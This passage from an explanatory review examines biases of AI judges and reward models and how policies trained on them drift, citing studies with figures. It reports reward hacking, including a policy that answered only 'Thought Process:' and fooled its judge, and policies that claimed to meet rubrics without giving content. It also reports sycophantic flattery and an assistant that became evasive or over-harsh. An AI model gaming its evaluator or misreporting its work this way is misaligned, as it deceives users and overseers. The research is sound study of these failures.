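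Because agreement was so low, new raters would probably reverse many of the individual verdicts, and some of the 39.4% must be noise. The overall rates are more reliable, because random voting would pull them towards 50% and people chose the longer version much less often than that. Their 50% on sycophancy may mean only that they had no consistent preference. If so, the judges had a strong preference that people didn't share.

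### Newer judges, feature by feature

Zhou and colleagues ran the harder kind of test on 18 evaluators, starting from pairs in which people had chosen the better answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then added a feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rewritten pairs, and the team dropped any pair for which its verdict no longer matched the original human choice. The table gives the share of each evaluator's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. The last column is for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

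| Feature given to the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Confident phrasing | 35.3% | 5.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Flattery and agreement | 39.7% | 8.1% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 13.7% |
| Emotional tone | 22.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
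| Specific-looking detail | 45.5% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 7.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues credit this reasoning for the models' better results, but general ability may explain as much of the difference. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model without such reasoning, changed 12.4% of its correct verdicts across the team's twelve tests, almost the same as o4-mini's 12.3%. Training a model specifically as a judge did not guarantee robustness. Prometheus 7B, a small model trained for evaluation, changed 42.4%, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

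Some of the smaller percentages may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Over the twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence that it preferred the added features. The filtering may also have made the test too easy, since it removed the pairs that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

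To account for judges' inconsistency, Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed after the rewriting. They tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Most of the tests came from an earlier collection called CALM. The best-known flaw of AI judges, sensitivity to the order of the answers, has nearly disappeared. Swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two. Averaged over all twelve tests, however, the newer judges' error rates beyond chance were between 8.6 and 11.3 in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

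#### Length

The change is clearest for length. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in both sets of tests. All five judges from 2026 penalized it despite instructions to ignore length, and in some cases they rejected the better of two answers because it had been padded.

This may be partly sound judgement, although Lukassen and colleagues count it as a bias. Both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and padding makes an answer less clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters also disliked padding. Reasoning does not always prevent the older bias, as o4-mini's 30.5% shows.

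#### Lists and bold type

Formatting influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork reward model more than any other stylistic feature in the table. People also prefer structured answers, so this preference often does no harm. But when the worse answer was better formatted, the formatting overturned between one in seven and one in five of the stronger evaluators' correct verdicts. The three reasoning judges did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their results do not show whether the 2026 judges have improved further.

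#### Confidence

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI judges penalise expressions of uncertainty, while people do not. Such a judge would mark down the basil advice for adding "though a lack of nitrogen can look similar", even if the caution is justified. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, confident phrasing swayed the reasoning judges much less than it swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it led Prometheus 7B to change 68.4% of its correct verdicts.

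Citations can also make an answer sound authoritative, but some evaluators now react against them. The CALM paper described judges that trusted citations, while the typed decision models avoided them. The 2026 judges were also biased against the better answer when it carried a citation. Since the citations in these tests were invented, and some of them implausible, a careful human judge might also have held them against an answer.

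#### Praise

Praise can sway an AI judge when two answers are nearly equal, but it is usually too weak to make a clearly worse answer win. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges chose the agreeable version in 75% to 85% of pairs, while Zhou and colleagues found that flattery overturned only 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a judge in both studies. The results probably differ because Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers with the same content, while Zhou and colleagues compared answers of different quality.

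An evaluator's preference can affect training even if it only matters when answers are about equally good. In GRPO, many of the answers to a prompt will be that close in quality, and praise may then determine which one gets the higher reward.

A test that counts only flipped verdicts can miss smaller effects. Citations, emotional rewriting, a claimed majority opinion or a change of order shifted the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 10 percentage points on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues point out that if developers use such probabilities as rewards, these shifts reach the model being trained even when the verdict stays the same.

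#### Generic statements

There is little evidence that AI judges have become better at handling vague answers. The three judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues, including the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed with people most about vagueness and length. The closest test in Zhou and colleagues' set covers the opposite problem, false precision, by adding specific-looking but useless detail to the worse answer, such as extra decimal places. This almost never misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a judge that resists false precision may still overrate vagueness. An answer that says yellow leaves "can have many causes" is flawed because of what it leaves out, so it contains no error for a judge to catch.

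#### Reward models

Many reward models are still easy to mislead with style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five on a set of human votes where people had preferred one answer but style favored the other. Before any correction, the models picked the answer people had preferred between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A small model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series had one of the lowest scores, 22.9%, although larger versions were among the most robust in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The votes were selected for this conflict, so the figures do not show how often reward models are wrong on ordinary pairs of answers.

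### When a preference is a bias

Some of these preferences may be right. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, argues that users often care about an answer's style, tone and character as well as its correctness. For example, numbered steps make instructions for repotting a plant easier to follow, so an evaluator that gave no credit for them would poorly reflect the user's preferences.

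Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare how often an evaluator chooses the altered version with how often humans do for the same feature, rather than expecting a good evaluator to choose it half the time. By that standard, 89.5% is acceptable for structure, but 47.5% is too high for jargon.

Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on whose judgement it is compared with. When adding jargon, GPT-4o was told to write for "a technically proficient audience", but the raters were members of the public who had passed a test for AI-related tasks. Doctors might have chosen the technical version of a medical answer more often, and with good reason. People can also miss a factual error in a well-written answer. A preference for certain wording is therefore a bias only if it differs from the judgement of people who understand the subject and the reader's needs, or if it leads the evaluator to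 choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

This question is still open for emotional tone. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better of two maths or science answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Judges from 2026 also reacted to such rewriting, at least as much as those from 2024. A fearful tone is odd in a solution to an equation, and the rewriting may have made the answers harder to follow.

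Some rewrites changed almost every AI judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. Either the items in the first group are hard for any model, or rewriting them changed more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only human judgements of the same items could show which explanation is right.

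## Does the taste for pleasant wording come from people or from the evaluator?

People and evaluators both contribute, in ways that differ by feature. People tend to choose longer, tidier and more confident answers, and evaluators have learned to do the same. Evaluators also overrate jargon and vague generalities, which people mostly dislike. Agreement with the user is harder to attribute to one or the other, because some groups of raters reward it even when the user is wrong and others don't.

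A reward model trained on human labels can inherit people's tastes directly. A judge may inherit them indirectly, because its developer has usually trained it on human feedback to make it a better assistant. That training may also affect what it approves of. If evaluators' tastes came only from people, evaluators would favour each feature about as much as people do when judging the same answers.

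### Agreement with the user

The best-known early evidence that the taste comes from people is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested five AI assistants trained on human feedback and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

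To see whether human labels might be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affects the choice when the others are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

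Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. In a separate test, people and reward models tended to prefer an answer that corrected the user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it, but they did not do so reliably.

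The regression did not account for whether the user was right. A good answer agrees with a user who correctly says that their basil needs better drainage. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to classify each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then rate how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the human majority on whether an answer had agreed inappropriately in 92% of 299 test items.

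They applied it to three collections of human choices: the Anthropic data, in which crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries and was designed to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

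| Users' claims | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. In the Anthropic data, much of the preference for agreement that had looked like a taste for sycophancy appears where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can still learn from the labels to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

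*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for factual errors in Chatbot Arena votes, which is harder to excuse. The study had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which of two answers showed more of each of 40 traits, then compared its labels with people's choices. In about 5% of Chatbot Arena pairs, Gemini marked one answer as more inclined to agree with the user despite a factual error, and users chose that answer about 64% of the time. In MultiPref, a collection labelled by both experts and non-experts, annotators chose it only about 32% of the time, although such pairs were even rarer there.

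One possible reason for the difference is that Chatbot Arena users are judging replies to their own messages. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies of a case where the user has even more at stake, advice about a conflict with another person. Participants rated a sycophantic model higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

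In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them excessively. The company had added a reward signal to its training based on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers. That signal was human feedback, although people often cite the episode as a failure of AI feedback. This is only one case, and withdrawing the whole update does not show how much any one part of it was to blame.

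### Length and lists

People favor length and formatting much more strongly than praise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured these preferences in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first stated how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations, each starting with up to four models answering the same prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100.

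Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt while holding the other measured features constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 extra points, more than for any other feature. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 extra points, in lists and headings with 1.93, and in stock praise and reassurance, such as "great question", with only 0.09.

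Raw choices can make praise look more popular than that. In MultiPref, when one answer complimented the user's question more than the other, annotators chose it about 73% of the time. But complimentary answers may also be longer or friendlier, and Findeis and colleagues' figures do not separate these effects. The two datasets also differ in their annotators and models, so comparing them does not show how much a compliment alone affects the choice.

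People may like the extra information that usually comes with length but dislike padding. That would reconcile the preference for length with the controlled tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people usually rejected the padded version of an answer. Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, and 12.9% broke off mid-sentence because they had reached a length limit, so a longer answer often contained more information.

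A reward model fitted to ratings like PRISM's could easily learn to reward length itself, because length and content are never separated in its training data. It would then overrate padding that the people who supplied the ratings would not have liked. The evaluator learns a statistical pattern from people's choices, but the error comes from applying that pattern where it no longer holds.

Asking raters what they value would not reveal whether they reward wording over substance. On average, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100. Chen and colleagues tested whether participants who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to a text feature meant to represent it, and found no reliable effect on average. This is partly because the features were crude. The one for factual answers, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words.

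The priorities matched people's ratings better when the team measured each quality by how other participants had perceived it. People who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong in it. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with more lists and headings as more helpful. Someone can therefore sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative, without noticing how much its length affected that impression. To find out whether labels favour length, developers have to measure length directly.

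Developers may also have an incentive to cater to such tastes. According to Findeis and colleagues, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena in 2025 gave longer, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted answers than the publicly released version in almost every comparison. The data do not show why the versions differed, but Chatbot Arena voters tend to favour longer answers and more formatting.

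### People and an AI judge on the same pairs

Similar tastes could still differ in strength. MultiPref makes it possible to check, because each of its 10,000 pairs has labels from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. Findeis and colleagues summarised each annotator's taste for a trait with a number they call its strength:

$$\text{strength} = (2 \times \text{agreement} - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

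Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in the trait. Agreement is how often, in those pairs, the annotator chose the answer with more of it. Choosing at random gives a strength of 0. The answers differed in length in about 96% of pairs, so GPT-4 Turbo's strength of 0.38 for length means it chose the longer answer in about 70% of those pairs. The experts did so in about 66%.

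| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

All the annotators had preferences in the same direction, as we would expect if AI judges inherit their taste from people. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were the strongest and the experts' were the weakest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts do.

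Random mistakes by the human annotators cannot fully explain why GPT-4 Turbo had a stronger taste for formal language than the non-experts did. People get tired and click the wrong button, which pulls the measured strength of every preference towards 0, so a perfectly consistent judge with the same tastes would appear to have stronger ones. But random mistakes would shrink all of a person's preferences by the same proportion, and the gaps in the table are uneven. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length was only about 3% stronger than the non-experts', while its preference for formal language was about 36% stronger.

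This comparison covers only one judge, and an old one. Judges from 2026 penalise padding, so the close match on length may no longer hold.

### Where the evaluator adds its own errors

An evaluator that cannot tell which answer is correct has to rely on something else, and wording is the easiest thing to observe. Findeis and colleagues' check of their AI labels gives an idea of how large the gap between judging correctness and judging wording can be. Two team members labelled 101 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers for ten traits, then compared their labels with those of several models, counting only the pairs where both the people and the model had marked the trait as applicable.

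GPT-4o mini agreed with the two people about which answer was longer 91% of the time, but about which was more factually correct only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a single pass, agreed with them 95% and 64% of the time. The two people agreed with each other about factual correctness in 90% of cases, so the questions were not too difficult to judge.

GPT-5 mini did much better, agreeing on factual correctness 96% of the time. The test was small, and the score included only cases where the model gave the same verdict on every repeated attempt. Still, the result suggests that stronger models rely less on wording, at least for the everyday questions people ask on Chatbot Arena. On questions that only a specialist could settle, a strong judge may have the same trouble GPT-4o mini had here.

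The models' labels also hint that a judge may instead rely on length, structure and confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to mark the same answers as more factually correct, longer, more structured and more confident. Findeis and colleagues note that good answers may often have all these qualities, but that the labelling model's own biases may exaggerate the correlation.

#### Favouring its own family

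A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. One proposed reason is that such text is more predictable to a language model, and that language models score predictable text higher. Findeis and colleagues looked for signs of this preference by having Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same 4,971 comparisons between GPT-4o's answers and those of ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Neither judge belongs to the GPT family, so the GPT models provided a baseline.

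On factual correctness, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the Claude models about 0.17 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. It also scored the GPT models about 0.07 higher, so about 0.10 of the difference was specific to its own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Gemini models no comparable advantage on this trait. Averaged over all 40 traits, the shift towards the labeller's own family was 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude, on a scale from −1 to 1.

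These small averages are only weak evidence that self-preference is unimportant. The labellers were asked which answer showed more of a trait, not which was better, and many of the traits, such as conciseness, are good in some answers and bad in others. The 0.10 for factual correctness could also mean that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised real strengths that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Findeis and colleagues treat self-preference as only a possible cause.

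#### Errors that evaluators share

Adding a second judge from another company doesn't correct the first judge's bias if both share it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured agreeable answers far more than people did, so a majority vote among the three would probably have favoured them too. The four reward models were even less independent, because all four were trained on the same collection of labels.

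Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the style of the ten models very similarly. When both sets of judgments showed a significant difference from GPT-4o in a trait, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. Most of these shared judgments are probably right, but because they match so closely, one model's approval adds little independent support to the other's.

#### The judge's instructions

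Some of an evaluator's taste comes from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalogue of 3,602 values for ones that might lead an evaluator to favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the verdicts of an evaluator that used one of two matching rubrics, which either emphasised one of these values or played it down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often.

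The effect is modest, considering that the team chose the values because they might cause trouble. Values picked at random moved the result in both directions. Still, the effect shows that a developer can add a taste for agreement without new human labels, by asking a judge to reward something that sounds desirable.

### Which explanation fits which feature

The idea that evaluators inherit their preferences from people fits length, lists and bold type best. People favour all three in ordinary comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured them in the same pairs. The evaluator also extends the preference for length to padding.

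The preference for confident phrasing also seems to come from people. When two answers differed in confidence, people chose the more confident one 61% to 65% of the time in Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. Chatbot Arena users chose the answer that acknowledged its limits more openly only about 41% of the time, but choices in the other two collections were close to even. The earlier finding that AI judges penalise uncertainty and people don't may therefore depend on which people are asked.

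The preference for jargon and vagueness seems to come more from the evaluator, because people in the controlled tests usually rejected both. The evaluator plausibly favors them because it can't check the content, and technical vocabulary and broad coverage can both make an answer look knowledgeable. No experiment described here has tested that explanation directly. Formal language falls in between, since people like it but GPT-4 Turbo favored it more.

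A taste for praise and agreement can come from people or from the judge, depending on who supplied the labels and what the judge was told to value. Users voting on replies to their own messages can reward agreement with a mistake, while Community Alignment's annotators tended to mark such replies down. Even when the labels don't favour agreement, a judge told to reward supportiveness can introduce that preference.

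How developers can correct a bias depends on where it comes from. More of the usual human labels should help against jargon and vagueness, because people tend to choose answers without them. For length, the same labels would mostly repeat the pattern the evaluator has already learned, so developers would need pairs in which the shorter answer contains just as much information, or annotators who check the content before choosing.

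## What happens to a model trained on such verdicts?

A model trained on a biased evaluator's verdicts drifts towards the wording the evaluator overrates. The documented results range from a comforting phrase in otherwise sound answers to a model that stopped answering questions altogether. How far the model drifts depends on how long training lasts and how much its answers still differ in quality.

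### How selection enlarges a small bias

Suppose an evaluator's score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{style}$$

where style stands for any pleasant habit of wording, such as compliments. Across the policy's answers to a prompt, quality and style vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 0.3 for quality and 1 for style. A policy that already knows the right advice but can phrase it in many ways might look like this.

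The score then has a variance of 0.3² (from quality) + 0.5² (from style) = 0.34, and a standard deviation of 0.58. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best-scoring of 16 answers raises the expected score by about 1.03. Quality and style contribute in proportion to their variances, so about 0.76 of this gain comes from style and 0.27 from quality. Picking with an evaluator that ignored style would have raised quality by 0.53, so the bias removes about half of the possible improvement in quality.

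Picking from 16 answers can only find answers the policy already writes occasionally. Training goes further because it moves the policy towards the winning answers, then draws the next 16 from the changed policy. A level of style that was once exceptional becomes average, and selection continues from there. If the spreads stayed the same, five rounds would add 3.8 points to the score through style and 1.4 through quality.

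In practice, answers may stop differing in quality before they stop differing in style. There are only a few useful things to say about yellow basil leaves, and once nearly every answer includes them, selection can do little more to improve quality, but the policy can still add another compliment. If the spread of quality shrinks to 0.1, the best of 16 gains 0.87 from style and only 0.03 from quality. Stock phrases also fit more prompts than good advice does. "What a thoughtful question!" can raise the score on almost any prompt, while a remark about drainage helps only with potted plants.

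So far, the answers have still been getting better, only more slowly than the score suggests. Quality falls outright if style comes at its expense, for example because compliments take up space that advice would have filled. Let σ be the spread of quality and ρ the correlation between quality and style. Selection raises quality if the following covariance is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative:

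$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{score}) = \sigma^2 + 0.5\,\rho\,\sigma$$

With a spread of 0.3, quality falls only if the correlation is below −0.6, a strong conflict. With a spread of 0.1, quality falls if the correlation is below −0.2. The same policy can therefore improve early in training and get worse later, while its score rises throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured curves of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Both scores came from reward models, so the curves show where two models diverged, and people might have disagreed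 with both.

### Stock reassurances in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues cite those curves to explain what happened when they trained their assistant for too long. It became too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. When a prompt asked whether white people are superior to other races, one reply firmly rejected the idea and explained the harm racism does. It then called the question understandable, assured the user of their worth and offered to listen. Unlike the rejection, this reassurance doesn't answer the question and could follow almost any hostile prompt, much as "Okay" could open almost any of the counselling model's replies.

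Among several fixes, the team rewrote some of the principles to steer the judge away from accusatory or overreacting answers. They also found that drawing each comparison's principle from a set of 16 made the reward model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout.

Other fixes changed the labels. When the judge chose without writing out its reasoning, its probabilities worked much better as labels than a plain 0 or 1. When it reasoned first, restricting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and restricting them to between 40% and 60%, the range Bai and colleagues adopted, helped more. They report the effects of all these fixes as qualitative impressions, which are weak evidence of how much each one helped.

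Human labels led to a similar drift in the same experiments. Crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained entirely on human labels declined late in its training. The team suspects that the assistant was becoming more evasive, which raters had rewarded in the older labels it was trained on but no longer did under their new instructions.

### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge was misled even though it had correct answers to compare with. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and it was trained on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large. It compared each response with the reference answer and returned YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0.

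During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The trained policy then answered 5,000 other questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to the rest with similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

The run included a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01, which was evidently too weak. If the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of replying with only "Thought Process:", a policy that always gave this reply would lose about 0.14 points per answer (0.01 times 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million), compared with an average reward of about 0.9.

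Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten fixed responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" in four languages and two longer opening phrases. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted such a response, on average and for the worst combination of response and collection.

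| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. As evidence, they report that removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of more open questions. Having the judge reason in writing and take a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help, and on the arithmetic problems it raised Qwen2.5-7B's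 acceptance rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

The last two rows of the table are evaluators built from Qwen2.5-7B. An earlier team had trained Multi-sub RM on 160,000 responses labelled as correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on the same data plus 20,000 responses that they cut off after the first sentence and labelled as incorrect. A typical one says only that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average. None of the ten test responses appeared in this training data, so Master-RM had learned more than a list of phrases to reject.

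Most of the improvement came before the truncated responses were added. The average fell from 12.6% to 1.1% with ordinary training as an evaluator, although the specialised evaluators also used a different prompt. Adding the truncated responses lowered the average further, to 0.1%, and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%, with little harm to ordinary judging. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Master-RM's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

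These tests used fixed responses, and Zhao and colleagues do not report training a new policy against Master-RM. That would be a harder test, because a policy in training tries a great many responses, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The team's search for short sentences similar in meaning to the known openers shows how many candidates there are. GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the arithmetic problems.

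### Long, over-accommodating replies

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to spot than a policy that writes two words. The policy still wrote full replies while moving away from what it was supposed to learn. Its task was to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The training data came from 11,118 written dialogues, which the team split at every turn to make about 76,000 examples.

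The policy and the judge both began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. The judge compared each predicted reply with the real one, awarding up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the real reply. The policy learned from these scores through GRPO, with 16 replies per conversation. One version of the policy replied directly, and another wrote out its reasoning first.

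Over training, the judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The team also trained models on the real replies, without a judge, and compared all the models on two other measures. The first was the average log-probability each model assigned to real human replies, where closer to zero is better. For the second, two people compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which were real.

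| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Making real replies likelier, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The human comparisons are stronger evidence than the log-probabilities, because a model's log-probability can fall merely because it has adopted unusual phrasing, even if it still follows the conversation. Both judge-trained models went from winning more than a third of the human comparisons to winning none.

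The trained models' replies became far too long, with repeated affirmations and exaggerated politeness. Some restated details from the conversation, asked needless questions or copied recent lines word for word. Others used brackets to offer several possible replies at once. The scoring criteria probably encouraged much of this. A judge that checks whether a reply includes all the information in the real reply may not deduct anything for extra material, so a model can improve its chances of a high score by saying more.

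Gandhi and colleagues blocked some simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the policy then found other tricks. Written reasoning made the problem worse when the judge supplied the reward, but helped when the reward was the probability of the real reply. The reasoning seems to have helped the policy with whatever the reward measured.

The team had checked its judging method before training. On 50 examples, scores from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on both criteria. Qwen2.5-3B's scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's, so the team used the cheaper model. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. The check also used examples from before training, which could not include the long, effusive replies that training later produced.

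The tricks were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, although Gandhi and colleagues give no figure. They did not train a policy against Claude because of the cost. The result therefore shows that tricks learned from a weak judge only partly carry over to a stronger one, but it doesn't show what a policy would learn if it were trained against the stronger judge.

This task also makes wordiness look especially bad, because a long, helpful reply is almost by definition wrong when the aim is to sound like someone chatting about their day. The same reply from an assistant might only be tedious.

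### Claims of quality in place of content

The models trained in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) learned to describe a good answer instead of giving one. The team, from New York University and Meta, trained small open models on science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or not met, without explanation. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight available.

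Before reinforcement learning, each policy learned from a larger teacher model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher was given the rubric and wrote answers designed to score well, which the policy learned to imitate. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote the answers itself, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teacher, which was again given the rubric.

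After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy that had started from imitation was making claims about its own answers. Its answer to a question that required a derivation in statistical physics included the sentence "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and a claim that it met the rubric's criteria, but the excerpt that Wang and colleagues print contains no derivation. The judge gave the answer full marks. The distilled policy's answer to the same question contained explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

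To find out how common such claims were, the team searched each policy's answers for phrases about rubrics, correctness or completeness. The search flagged 75.2% of answers from the policy that began with imitation and 1.7% from the distilled policy. The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or only a heading.

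| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Since unflagged answers kept their scores, the flagged answers from the imitation-trained policy must have lost about 0.57 points each on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, which alone reduced the score to 0.422. The judge could therefore detect missing content, but the original prompt had not led it to check for it.

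The distilled policy's tiny drop in average score is less informative. Only 1.7% of its answers went through the stricter grading, so its average could not have dropped by more than about 0.017 unless some regraded scores fell below zero. This procedure would also have missed any trick the policy had learned that did not use the listed phrases.

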